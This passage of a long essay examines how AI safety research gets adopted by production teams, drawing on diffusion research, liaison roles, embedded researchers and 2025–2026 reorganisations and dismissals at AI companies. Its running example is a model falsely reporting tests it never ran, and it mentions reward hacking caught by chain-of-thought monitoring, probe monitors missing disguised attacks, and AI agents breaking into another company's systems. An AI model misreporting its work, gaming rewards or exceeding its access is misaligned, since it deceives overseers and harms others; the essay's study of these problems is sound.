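The fall in refusals also looks larger in the announcement than in the table. Anthropic reports an 87 per cent drop, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent, but the drop from the table's 0.073 per cent is about a third. The 0.38 per cent came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, where it amounts to about 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic said at the time that the rise was not statistically significant.

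Cunningham and colleagues measured the final refusal rate in a month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, in which the system processed real requests and recorded its decisions without acting on them. Engineers can learn from such a trial how often a monitor would annoy customers before it affects any of them. The team also adapted the probe to the serving system by replacing the average of the last 16 scores, used in training, with a running average, which needs only one stored number.

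Even a monitor that uses little compute took many people to install. Kramár and six coauthors thank 15 people from another group at Google who worked on putting probes into Gemini. A probe reads the model's internal state as the model runs, so it is closer to Shah's example of a difficult change than a dataset is.

Both monitors have gaps an engineer needs to know about. The selected Gemini probe missed 42 per cent of attacks disguised as stories, about twice Flash's rate, and Kramár and colleagues say their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. The two papers also can't show that proposals of this kind succeed more often than others, because Shah co-wrote the Gemini paper, so it isn't an independent test of his advice, and companies rarely publish papers about monitors they turned down.

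### The dataset proposal, rewritten

The researcher in the invented example could prepare a different proposal. Before changing anything, she asks the engineer what would stop him from using her data, and he names lower coding or mathematics scores and longer replies.

She then tries alternatives to the dataset. The best of 30 instructions reduces false reports from 10 to 7 per cent. If it had reduced them to 5 per cent, she would have proposed the instruction and dropped the dataset. A program could compare each reply with the log, but only in the company's own coding tool, because customers who run the model in their own software keep their own logs. She also finds that 5,000 of her conversations work almost as well as all 20,000, and she shortens them because the originals made the model's replies 9 per cent longer.

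| The engineer's question | The answer in the proposal |
|---|---|
| What is the problem? | The current model claims tests it didn't run in 10% of 1,000 coding tasks. |
| What should we do? | Add these 5,000 conversations to the next post-training trial. |
| Does it work on our model? | Yes. With the latest model and its usual training mix, false reports fell to 5.5%. |
| Is there a simpler fix? | The best instruction reached 7%. A log check covers only our own coding tool. |
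| What could it damage? | Coding rose 0.1 points on 16,000 tasks, with a margin of 0.5 either way. Mathematics showed no clear change. |
| Will replies be slower? | They are about 1% longer. |
| Who does the work? | Post-training adds the data. The safety team supplies the chips for the trial and investigates any drop in scores. |
| When do we drop it? | If the coding score falls by more than half a point in the full run. |

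The answer about coding takes the most work. Suppose the old and new versions get different results on 10 per cent of the tasks. With *n* tasks, the 95 per cent margin of error on the change in score is about

1.96 × √(0.1 / *n*).

With 2,000 tasks, the margin of error is 1.4 points, so the test could show no change even if the model had lost a full point. With 16,000 tasks, the margin is 0.5 points, so a result of no change would make a drop of more than half a point unlikely. If the company doesn't have that many tasks, the researcher should report the wider margin and agree on a looser limit with the engineer.

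The engineer could no longer refuse because he didn't know how the data would affect latency, though he could still refuse because his priorities differ from the researcher's. The offer to investigate any drop also saves him some work.

### Problems that nobody can measure yet

Shah's tests favour problems that someone can measure on a current model. A researcher might object that the most important problems can't be measured that way, and Shah's own views partly support this objection. He first worried about AI because people might not be able to oversee models smarter than themselves, or to follow reasoning that had become alien to them. He said that current systems basically don't pose these problems, so the success of today's methods is little evidence of how well they will handle them. He also accepted that a misaligned model might behave well until it was powerful enough to succeed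 at something else. Even good research on that danger may have no launch metric to improve.

Shah replies that work which only explains a phenomenon can lead to better solutions later, but researchers shouldn't expect a company to spend much time reading it now. His own team also looks beyond the next launch, usually three months to five years ahead. That leaves room for some problems that current products don't have, but less for those that may only appear with much more capable systems.

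The history of probes supports both the objection and the reply. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to find out what information the layers of a neural network contain. They weren't offering a production team a monitor, and their work would probably have failed Shah's tests. About ten years later, probes were screening requests to Gemini. This is one success chosen with hindsight, and many other ideas from 2016 presumably never found a use. But if companies and universities had supported only research that a production team could adopt at once, Google DeepMind might have had no probes to improve.

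Researchers can sometimes get work on a future problem adopted sooner by turning the problem into an evaluation, which is one of the easier things for a company to use. Nobody can yet test how people would oversee a model far more capable than any expert, but a researcher could test whether non-specialists catch a current model's mistakes in a subject where it outperforms them. However, the evaluation may not resemble the real problem closely enough, and a good score might make a company worry less than it should.

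## Do liaison roles work, and what do they cost the people in them?

Even a well-prepared proposal needs someone to take it to the right people. In the invented example, the researcher eventually did this herself, but a company could give the job to a liaison, whose role formally includes contact with the other group. A liaison who knew the post-training team might have mentioned latency before the researcher wrote 20,000 long conversations. Most research on such roles is about change agents, engineers, doctors and software developers. The evidence from AI companies consists of insiders' advice and one bitter dispute.

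### What a change agent does

*Diffusion Networks* (Murcott, 2007), a set of lecture notes on Rogers's book, lists a change agent's seven tasks in order. The table applies them to a safety liaison who wants the post-training team to use the data on honest test reports.

| Task | What the liaison might do |
|---|---|
| Develop a need for change | Show engineers transcripts in which their own model claims tests it never ran |
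| Establish an exchange of information | Ask what worries them about the next launch, and help with some of it |
| Diagnose the problem | Find out which part of training rewards false reports |
| Create an intent to change | Agree on what trial result would make the data worth using |
| Turn the intent into action | Put the data in the team's format and help start the trial |
| Stabilise adoption | Measure false reports in the next version and answer complaints |
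| End the relationship | Hand the data and the test to an engineer who can maintain them |

A liaison could easily neglect the last two tasks, because her manager may be satisfied once the data is in one model. But companies keep training new models, and an engineer who puts together the next training mix may drop data if he doesn't know its purpose. Ending the relationship well also goes against the liaison's own interests, because it makes her less necessary.

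Rogers found that successful change agents tend to make more effort to contact clients and to put clients' needs ahead of their own agency's targets. They also tend to have more empathy with clients, to have more in common with them, to be credible in their eyes, and to work through local opinion leaders.

Most of these findings are correlations. Rogers also reported that change agents have more contact with clients who are better educated and of higher status, and such people tend to adopt new practices early anyway. Suppose that 20 of 100 engineers already care about safety and half of them would use a new test, while a tenth of the other 80 would. A liaison talks to 16 of the interested engineers and 10 of the others, and changes nobody's mind. Of the 26 engineers she talked to, 9 use the test (35 per cent), compared with 9 of the other 74 (12 per cent), so her effort appears to have nearly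 tripled adoption. Credibility is also hard to interpret, because a client may come to trust a change agent only after the new practice has worked.

One small experiment avoids this problem. Leathers, Spielfogel and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of a Change Agent on Use of Evidence-Based Mental Health Practices*, randomly assigned 57 staff at a child welfare agency to either the usual training in a behavioural method or the same training plus contact with a change agent. The group with a change agent used the method more. This suggests that a change agent can make a difference, but 57 people at one agency are too few to show how large it is. The experiment also can't show which of Rogers's factors mattered, or whether any extra attention would have had the same effect.

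Murcott names social marginality and information overload as two persistent problems of the role. A change agent is socially marginal because she works between her agency and her clients and doesn't fully belong to either. The agency wants people to adopt its practice, while clients want help with their own problems. A safety liaison who spends a week fixing an engineer's slow test may win his trust, but her own team may wonder what she has achieved for safety.

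Overload can start well before a liaison is busy all the time. Suppose requests reach her at random and take a day each on average, though some take much longer. Under the simplest model in queueing theory, the average wait before she starts on a request is

*u* / (1 − *u*) days,

where *u* is the share of her working time that requests fill. The wait is 4 days when *u* is 80 per cent, 9 days at 90 per cent and 19 days at 95 per cent. An engineer with a launch in two weeks can't use an answer that takes four. The liaison therefore has to refuse some requests, and either group may conclude that she favours the other.

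### Why a less expert person may persuade better

According to Dearing (2023), a well-trained change agent looks for opinion leaders, champions of the innovation and paraprofessional aides among the people she wants to reach, instead of trying to persuade everyone directly. A paraprofessional aide has less training than a change agent but more contact with clients, and often comes from the clients' own group.

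Rogers explained the aides' advantage by distinguishing two kinds of credibility. Competence credibility is the belief that a person knows the subject, and professionals usually have more of it. Safety credibility, a term unrelated to AI safety, is the belief that a person is trustworthy and isn't trying to manipulate anyone, and clients tend to see it in people like themselves. Nelida, the health worker in Los Molinas, knew far more about germs than any housewife there, but a respected neighbour who boiled her water would have had no agency target to meet, so the other housewives would have had less reason to suspect her motives.

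Another reason is risk. Robinson (2009) writes in *A summary of Diffusion of Innovations* that people want reassurance from someone they know who has already adopted the practice without embarrassment or loss. For an engineer, that could be a colleague who used the new data in the previous model.

Aides also need a reason to learn the practice properly. In the Malawi trial, ordinary farmers persuaded their neighbours only when they could earn a reward. A company that asks an engineer to act as a safety aide without giving him time or credit for it will probably get little from the role. He will also need an expert to consult, because a trusted aide can spread a mistake quickly.

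Rogers warned that aides sometimes adopt the clothes and speech of the professionals, and so lose the likeness that made them useful. He called this inauthentic professionalisation. It could happen to an engineer who moved to the safety team full time and stopped working on launches. After a year he would know more about safety but less about the current training system, and his former colleagues might see him as another outsider. Having him spend only one day a week on safety work would reduce this risk.

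### Gatekeepers among engineers

In the 1960s and 1970s, Thomas Allen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how technical information reached engineers in research and development laboratories. A few people in each laboratory read more of the professional literature than their colleagues and knew more people outside. Their colleagues often went to them for advice, so outside knowledge arrived in two steps. Allen called the people who brought this knowledge in technological gatekeepers. The role was informal, although most gatekeepers were also project supervisors.

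*External Communication and Project Performance* (1980), by Michael Tushman and Ralph Katz, compared projects with and without gatekeepers in a single research and development organisation to test whether gatekeepers improve a project's results. Gatekeepers linked a project to outside knowledge effectively only when its work was "locally oriented", meaning it depended on the organisation's own problems and methods. When the work was "universally oriented", as in scientific research, direct contact between project members and outsiders was more effective.

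Scientists in a field share terms and problems with colleagues elsewhere, so a safety researcher can read another laboratory's paper without a translator. Production work at an AI company is mostly local, since it depends on the company's code, chips and training mix, so an engineer may need a gatekeeper to tell him which ideas from safety research could work in his system. But Tushman and Katz observed which projects had gatekeepers rather than assigning them, so good projects may also have attracted well-connected people.

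Few people are suited to the role. Tushman and Thomas Scanlan argued in 1981 that a person can carry information across a boundary only if she is well connected on both sides. Someone with many contacts outside may hear about a useful method but have nobody inside who will listen. Each group also develops its own language and habits, which take time to learn, and time spent with one group leaves less for the other. If a fifth of a company's 100 technical staff were well connected inside their own team, a fifth were well connected outside it, and the two were independent, only four people would be both. There would be fewer if people with many contacts in one group tended to have fewer in the other.

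Tushman and Scanlan's companion article, *Characteristics and External Orientations of Boundary Spanning Individuals* (1981), found that the characteristics of boundary spanners depended on their unit's work and on the boundary they crossed. A researcher who keeps in touch well with universities may therefore be a poor liaison to the training team. The article also found that people who crossed one boundary often crossed others. The best candidate for a safety liaison may already be her team's contact with the legal and security departments, in which case the added role could overload her.

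Appointing a liaison doesn't ensure that she will connect the groups. In a 2005 comparison of two cases, Natalia Levina and Emmanuelle Vaast distinguished people whom managers had nominated to connect groups from people who did so in practice. In their account, those who did so in practice took part in the work of both groups and had enough standing in each to negotiate on its behalf. Before creating a liaison post, a manager could ask engineers whom they consulted about safety in the past month. If several name the same person, she may need recognition and time for this work more than a new title.

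### What trials with doctors found

Medicine has the best evidence on whether influential peers change what their colleagues do. In a typical trial, researchers ask a hospital's doctors which colleagues' advice they value, then recruit those named most often to promote a clinical guideline. Afterwards they compare how often doctors follow the guideline at that hospital and at hospitals without such a campaign.

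Early results for opinion leaders looked better than later ones. Robinson notes that Rogers counted eight randomised trials by 2003, all successful. *Gathering opinion leader data for a tailored implementation intervention in secondary healthcare* reports that a later review by Cochrane, which collects and assesses medical evidence, covered 18 studies. The median gain in compliance was 12 percentage points, but the results ranged from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 72.

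*Local opinion leaders* (Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), the latest Cochrane review, covers 24 studies with 3,005 healthcare professionals, more than 337 hospitals and 350 primary care practices, according to Evidently Cochrane's *Using local opinion leaders to promote evidence-based practice*. Campaigns with opinion leaders raised compliance by 10.8 percentage points, so doctors who had followed a guideline in 50 of 100 cases would now follow it in about 61. The reviewers had moderate certainty in the evidence.

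An increase of this size is useful but not far above what other methods achieve. NHS Scotland's *Deploy effective behavioural change techniques* gives 9 per cent for opinion leaders, perhaps because it excludes campaigns that combined them with other methods. It gives 7 per cent for educational meetings and 6 per cent for visits from a trained educator. These figures come from separate reviews of different practices in different places, so the ranking could easily be wrong. A company shouldn't assume that a liaison would work better than a good training session.

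The trials also provide little evidence on how to choose or use an opinion leader. Cochrane reports that no study compared a team of leaders with a single one. *'It depends'*, an overview of 86 systematic reviews, questions the Cochrane review's usefulness because of this gap and because the studies gave too little detail to show how the leaders achieved their effect. The effect on patients is also uncertain. An AI company could have the same problem if its engineers ran a safety test more often but did not act on the results.

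The 10.8 points are a poor forecast for AI companies for two reasons. Clinical guidelines are usually backed by a good deal of evidence before a campaign starts, but an engineer may be the first to try a safety dataset on a large model. An engineer may also need someone else to accept the data, while a doctor can often follow a guideline on her own authority.

Opinion leaders can also lose influence in this role. Rogers warned that this happens when change agents use them too often, because their peers come to see them as part of the campaign. An engineer everyone trusts can probably speak up for a few safety proposals a year, but if he supports one every week, his colleagues may stop treating his opinion as independent.

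### Security champions

Software security has a similar problem, since developers want to release a product and security specialists want it to be hard to attack. Many companies appoint security champions, whom *Collaborative Application Security Testing for DevSecOps* (2022) describes as developers who pay special attention to security within their own teams. They pass on knowledge and connect their teams with the security specialists. In diffusion terms they resemble aides, because they have less expertise than the specialists but share their colleagues' code and deadlines.

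That work drew on webinars in which practitioners described their problems and remedies. They reported that developers were sometimes unwilling to take responsibility for security, and that it was unclear who had it. An AI company could have the same problem if engineers assume the safety team will catch any dangerous behaviour, while the safety team assumes engineers will report it.

*Secure Software Engineering in the Financial Services* (2021) draws on interviews with people who build financial software. One participant trained developers to become security champions, and another thought this was a good way to make security part of the process. The participants' employers mostly used agile methods, in which teams build software in short cycles. This pace could leave developers too little time to take full account of security, and a champion with no time set aside for the role would presumably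 have the same problem.

Neither work reports whether teams with champions produced safer software. Practitioners' approval is weak evidence, particularly when they run the programmes. Comparing teams with and without champions could also mislead, because teams that volunteer a champion probably care more about security already. A company with 40 teams could instead give champions to 20 chosen at random, and to the rest a year later. During that year, it could compare how many serious flaws reach customers from each group and how long the teams take to fix them. A similar trial with safety liaisons would be harder, because an AI company may have only a few training teams.

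Champions also benefit from being able to demonstrate an attack, which usually lets a developer see the flaw, and most companies already accept that they have to fix serious flaws. Safety liaisons often lack this advantage. They can show that a test report is false by pointing to the log, but they have no such demonstration when they are worried about how a much more capable model might behave.

### What a safety liaison would need

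Neel Nanda runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies how models produce their outputs internally. In a 2025 interview with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, he described how safety staff gain influence in a large company. He said that people in a company with thousands of employees protect different things, so the company doesn't behave like a single person with one goal, and that busy decision makers rely on advisers they trust.

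Nanda came to think he had been very wrong to assume that someone would already be working on any safety measure that was good for the company. In his view, companies generally don't employ anyone just to look for such missed opportunities. Many machine-learning staff also prefer to fix problems they can see now. A useful change can therefore go unmade even when nobody objects to it. If he is right, a liaison can help just by noticing that such a change is needed and making it.

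He thinks a safety specialist can be influential as a neutral technical adviser who doesn't exaggerate. He wants the Google DeepMind safety team to say when a claim is scaremongering, so that people listen when something really is worrying. Suppose that 5 of 100 candidate models have a serious problem. If a liaison warns about all 100, each warning has a 5 per cent chance of being right and gives an engineer no new information. If she warns about 10, including the 5 with a problem, she is right half the time. However, a liaison who warns less often may miss a dangerous model.

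This kind of influence takes time away from research. Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation organisation METR, had told Wiblin that technical people often join AI companies hoping to influence big decisions but lack the time and political skills to do it. Nanda saw some truth in this. He said that most people who improve safety at Google DeepMind leave dealing with the rest of the company to a few senior people, and that researchers support them by testing methods, reducing costs and writing the code. Appointing a liaison reproduces only part of this arrangement unless she also has researchers to call on.

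Nanda recommends looking for common ground between what colleagues want today and what may matter for safety later. His example is monitoring a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) to catch reward hacking, where the model scores well without doing the task properly. Reward hacking makes a product worse, so product staff have their own reasons to support the monitor. Once it exists, the safety team can extend it to more dangerous behaviour, which is easier than persuading engineers to build something new. For the false test reports, a liaison might start with the staff who answer customers' complaints about them.

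She would also need to judge how much work a proposal makes for other people. Anthropic found a feature inside Claude that represented the Golden Gate Bridge and turned it up until the model kept bringing up the bridge. Nanda imagined doing the same in Gemini with a concept such as "be ethical". The extra computation would be tiny, but someone would have to change the highly optimised code that serves the model, and everyone else who uses that code would have to check whether the change could break their work. A monitor that only reads the model's finished text would meet less resistance.

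It helps if a safety liaison brings finished code. Nanda contrasted asking busy engineers to build something with saying, "Please accept my pull request and it will happen" (a pull request is a completed code change submitted for approval). The liaison therefore needs permission to work in the production code and enough engineering skill not to break it. Finished code reduces the engineers' work, but reviewers still have to understand and maintain it.

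Nanda's remarks also suggest how the job might change the person who does it. He said he finds it a bit hard to keep a very different perspective from the people around him, and has to make an active effort. For companies where safety work meets more resistance, he recommended independent thinkers who are comfortable working with colleagues they disagree with on important matters. A liaison who spends four days a week with engineers may gradually accept their view of an acceptable risk. Sometimes she will be right to, having learned something about production. Regular meetings with the safety team would at least give her a chance to explain why she changed her mind.

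This advice closely matches what Shah said about proposals, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Shah is Nanda's manager and Nanda named him as an example of someone who has gained influence this way. Nanda gave no figures, and the interview didn't compare Google DeepMind's successful advisers with equally careful ones who had no effect.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the start of October 2026. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with the nonprofit METR. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and METR investigated the incident with OpenAI's agreement.

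The arrangement caused friction early on, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. OpenAI said that Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing its intellectual property. Korbak said he had raised concerns internally that METR wouldn't get enough access. OpenAI allowed a limited inquiry and put Korbak on the team that worked with METR. METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, to help analyse the logs. Korbak talked with him on OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

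On 1 September, *The Information* reported that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a new technique that made it more capable but made its reasoning less visible. OpenAI then began investigating a leak. Its security staff interviewed the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their messages to him to disappear. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

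Korbak posted his account on 8 October. He said he was "told verbally" that OpenAI had fired him over how he had communicated with METR (The Indian Express, 2026). He said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking its intellectual property. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he says he believes OpenAI dismissed the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

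OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They also referred to "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described in a public letter. They denied that the decisions were related to raising safety concerns and said the company never dismisses anyone for that. They also said many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations.

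The Hindustan Times report adds detail but doesn't settle the dispute. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, though this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Balesni said he had permission to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning visible, and that he had removed company secrets from it first. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies giving any to *The Information*.

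Wang's case appears to be different. She said OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She also said she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem, so it is unclear what the problem was.

Much of this remains unverified. OpenAI has not publicly said what information the three mishandled or how, and deleted messages may make this hard to check. Nobody has publicly established who gave *The Information* its story. It is unclear whether OpenAI had told Korbak which channels he could use with METR, or how it treated other staff who used Signal. The timing fits both accounts, because the three had publicly criticised the company and the leak inquiry had just taken place.

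In an earlier case, OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner belonged to the Superalignment team, and Izmailov had also spent time on it. It was not clear what information they had allegedly leaked. The two cases show that safety researchers at OpenAI can lose their jobs over contact with outsiders, but we can't tell whether OpenAI treats them more harshly than other employees because we don't know how it treats the others.

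The dismissals may affect other liaisons whichever account is right. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside organisations or raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from one side of the dispute, but the fear would be understandable, because saying less is the safest course for a researcher who can't find out why someone in a similar job was dismissed. Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors.

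Anthropic has since written down part of such a rule. It gave METR staff access similar to an employee's and told its employees to share information with them, except in categories such as the design of its models. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but that the three dismissed researchers criticised the limits on access.

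Korbak's position was riskier than that of a liaison between two teams at one company, because he dealt with people outside his company during a leak inquiry. An internal liaison has a milder form of the same problem. Suppose an engineer tells her in confidence that he plans to skip the test for false reports to save two days before a launch. If she tells the safety team, engineers may stop confiding in her. If she says nothing, she fails the people who gave her the job. The two teams could agree in advance that she must report any skipped safety test but may keep an engineer's private doubts about his own work to herself.

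## Does placing safety researchers inside training teams work?

An embedded researcher works in the other group rather than visiting it as a liaison does. In the invented example, the safety researcher could move her desk next to the post-training team, join the team for one launch, work there for years under her old manager, or start reporting to the head of post-training. People call all four arrangements embedding, but they change different things and carry different risks.

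### Four kinds of embedding

| Arrangement | What changes for her | What stays the same | How it could help her proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared desk area or chat channel | She hears what the engineers talk about | Her tasks, manager and targets | She learns that the last release was too slow and shortens her examples |
| A secondment of a few months | She does the team's work as well as her own | Her manager, and the job she returns to | She helps put together a training mix and sees one dataset crowd out another |
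| A permanent seat under her old manager | Her daily work and, in time, her vocabulary | Who decides her pay and promotion | She and the engineers settle on one meaning of "the data works" |
| A merged reporting line | Her manager, budget and targets | Her expertise | The head of post-training now answers for false test reports as well as coding scores |

A shared desk area is an easy way to increase the proportion of engineers among a safety researcher's contacts, which speeds up agreement in Golub and Jackson's model. A secondment adds shared tasks. After the researcher has spent a night restarting a failed training run, she knows how much trouble a late change causes the engineers, and they have seen that she can do the work. A permanent place on the training team gives people time to develop shared terms, since colleagues who check the same scores every morning soon find out if they mean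 different things by "regression".

Only a merger changes incentives directly. In Carlile's scheme, the other arrangements can help with a lack of shared terms and meanings, but a conflict of interests remains as long as the engineer is responsible for coding scores and the researcher isn't. A merger can settle that conflict in favour of either side. The head of post-training may start to care about false reports because his own manager asks about them, or the researcher may start to care about the launch date because her bonus depends on it. The merged team's targets therefore matter more than its place on the organisation chart.

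Merging two teams doesn't necessarily bring them into more contact. If a company gives them a common boss but leaves them on different floors, they may still rarely talk.

### How distance affects conversation

Thomas Allen, who identified the gatekeepers in engineering laboratories, also asked staff in several research and development organisations whom they talked to about technical matters, then compared their answers with the distances between their desks. In *Managing the Flow of Technology* (1977), he reported that the chance of two people talking at least once a week fell steeply over the first few metres and levelled off at a low value by about 30 metres. Members of the same department talked more than other pairs at a given distance, but their contact also declined with distance.

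Allen and the architect Gunter Henn argued in *The Organization and Architecture of Innovation* (2007) that a chat channel would not make up for physical distance, because people mostly telephone and write to the colleagues they also see. Their evidence predates companies that do much of their work in chat, so the effect of distance may be weaker now.

Allen's curve could also arise because managers seat people together when their work already requires them to talk. Christian Catalini avoided this problem by studying the Jussieu science campus in Paris, where asbestos removal forced laboratories to move regardless of whom they wanted as neighbours. In *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (2018), he estimated that sharing a location made two laboratories 3.5 times as likely to do joint research. Former neighbours did not collaborate less after a move separated them. This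 suggests that a seconded researcher could keep useful ties with the training team after returning to her own. Neighbouring laboratories also grew more alike in their topics and the literature they cited, which may be a drawback if the company wants the researcher to keep a different view.

Boudreau and colleagues (2017) tested much briefer contact in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*. They randomly assigned biomedical researchers at Harvard Medical School to 90-minute sessions where they shared information about their work. Attending the same session raised the chance that two people would apply for a grant together from 0.16 to 0.28 per cent. This was a 75 per cent increase, though more than 99 in 100 pairs still didn't apply together. The effect was larger for pairs in the same specialism, so sharing a room may increase collaboration less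 between a safety researcher and an engineer than between two engineers.

All of these studies counted conversations or joint projects between people who could choose their partners. An engineer can talk to the safety researcher every day without using the researcher's data to train the model.

### Embedded researchers in health services

Health services have tried placing researchers in their organisations more permanently. These embedded researchers typically have ties to both a university and a health organisation, and study problems that the organisation's staff want to solve. In their literature review, *The role of embedded research in quality improvement* (2017), Vindrola-Padros and colleagues stressed good relationships with staff and working out research questions with them. They also wrote that a researcher who becomes part of the team can find it hard to remain critical of it.

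Much of this literature consists of researchers' accounts of their own placements. These can describe the strains of the job in detail, but they can't show what would have happened without the researcher. People whose placements ended badly may also be less likely to write about them.

*The role and impact of research positions within health care settings in allied health* (Wenke and Mickan, 2016) reviewed studies of research posts in fields such as physiotherapy. The studies reported better research skills, a stronger research culture, and more publications and grants. They provided much less evidence on whether clinicians treated patients differently or patients did better. An AI company could make the same mistake by counting its embedded researchers' joint papers and meetings but not the changes they got adopted.

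Ward and colleagues compared British embedding schemes in *Embedding researchers into organisations* (2021) and found that their purposes and methods differed widely, so a good result from one scheme might not carry over to another. The experience of health services therefore supports the claim that embedding is workable and often strains the embedded researcher, but it provides little evidence of how much embedding improves the host's work.

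### Reorganisations in 2025 and 2026

AI companies have reorganized their safety staff several times, usually by moving whole teams. In one of the clearest cases of a merger with a training team, TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that OpenAI was moving its Model Behavior team into the larger Post Training team. The team's roughly 14 people shaped the personality of OpenAI's models and worked on problems such as flattery. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that this work should be closer to core model development. Only part of the team's work concerned safety, but its members now had the same head as the people who tuned the models.

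Chen gave a similar reason for a bigger change in July 2026, when OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who took the new title of vice president of research and safety. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), he wrote in a memo that much faster model training and shorter release cycles had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Johannes Heidecke, who had led the safety systems group since 2024, left the company.

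The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) reports that critics replied that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay or block a product. Both sides may overestimate the change, because the reorganisation joined the reporting lines near the top of the company. A safety researcher several levels below Glaese could have had the same desk, tasks and immediate manager in August as in June.

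Some changes dispersed a team's members instead of merging the team with another. In February 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Mission Alignment team after 16 months and gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist. A spokesperson described this as a routine reorganisation. The Next Web calls the team the successor to Superalignment, whose leaders had left after the dispute over computing power. But OpenAI had created Mission Alignment to work across the company on its mission and culture, so its dissolution is weak evidence about where technical safety research belongs.

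The preparedness team is a more relevant case because it assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this. Constantin's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the newspaper's account and later added the denial. An OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. OpenAI gave the same statement to ETV Bharat for *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

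The two accounts agree on much of the new arrangement. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* reports that senior staff in existing teams had taken over separate areas of risk, and that the team's leader, Dylan Scandinaro, stayed to work on AI that improves itself. The accounts differ over whether specialists in several teams who report to the same person still count as a team.

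Suppose a company splits 12 risk specialists evenly among four technical teams. Each specialist gains daily contact with the people who build the capability she assesses, but now has two specialist colleagues on her team instead of 11. She will probably learn sooner that a new model has become better at finding software flaws. She may be less likely to hear that it has also become better at hiding its activity, although the two abilities together could be much more dangerous than either alone. Constantin objected that no single team now had all the information. Jain might have it, but she would need time and staff to put it together.

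Repeated moves create their own problems. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were in a messy reorganisation when it emerged that those models had broken into other companies' systems. The timing doesn't show that the reorganisation contributed to the incident. But embedding relies on trust and shared terms, which develop slowly, and another reorganisation can separate people before they develop either.

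DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in late August that a responsibility team of about 90 people would leave Google DeepMind, which develops Google's models, in early September. The team would join the global affairs organisation, closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. Some people inside the company feared that the team would become less independent and less able to identify risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. If they are right, the move has the drawbacks of separation without its main benefit, independence, because a team far from the engineers can still depend on managers who want good publicity.

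People can also move from production to safeguarding. In an August 2026 post, Anthropic described moving about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Engineers who know the product code can presumably add safeguards to it faster than newcomers. But this work differs from alignment research, so the transfer doesn't show whether production engineers and safety researchers work better together in one team.

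### Does an insider still object?

The main objection to embedding is that researchers who join a training team may gradually adopt its priorities and stop objecting to its decisions. The main argument for it, which fits Chen's wish to involve safety staff earlier, is that people outside the team learn of problems too late. A researcher who first sees a model shortly before launch may have to settle for a filter when changing the training data would have worked better.

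These arguments concern different steps. For a researcher's warning to prevent harm, she has to learn of the problem in time, she has to raise it, and someone with authority has to act on it. The chance that all three happen is

*l* × *r* × *a*,

where *l* is the chance that she learns of the problem in time, *r* the chance that she then raises it, and *a* the chance that someone then acts. The table uses invented figures.

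| Researcher's position | *l* | *r* | *a* | Problems dealt with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a separate safety team | 40% | 90% | 50% | 18% |
| Embedded | 80% | 60% | 50% | 24% |
| Embedded, after she has adopted the team's priorities | 80% | 40% | 50% | 16% |

With these figures, embedding is better if the researcher raises at least 45 per cent of the problems she sees. The value of *a* could favour either arrangement, because an early objection is easier to act on but a separate team may have a formal right to delay a launch. Nobody has published these rates for any AI company, so Chen and his critics are still disagreeing about unknown numbers.

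A researcher's priorities can change without anyone putting pressure on her. In the earlier example, the researcher would accept new data at any risk to the coding scores below 67 per cent, while the engineer's limit was 20 per cent. Suppose that after she joins his team, her limit moves 5 per cent of the remaining distance towards his each month. After *t* months it is

20 + 47 × 0.95^*t* per cent.

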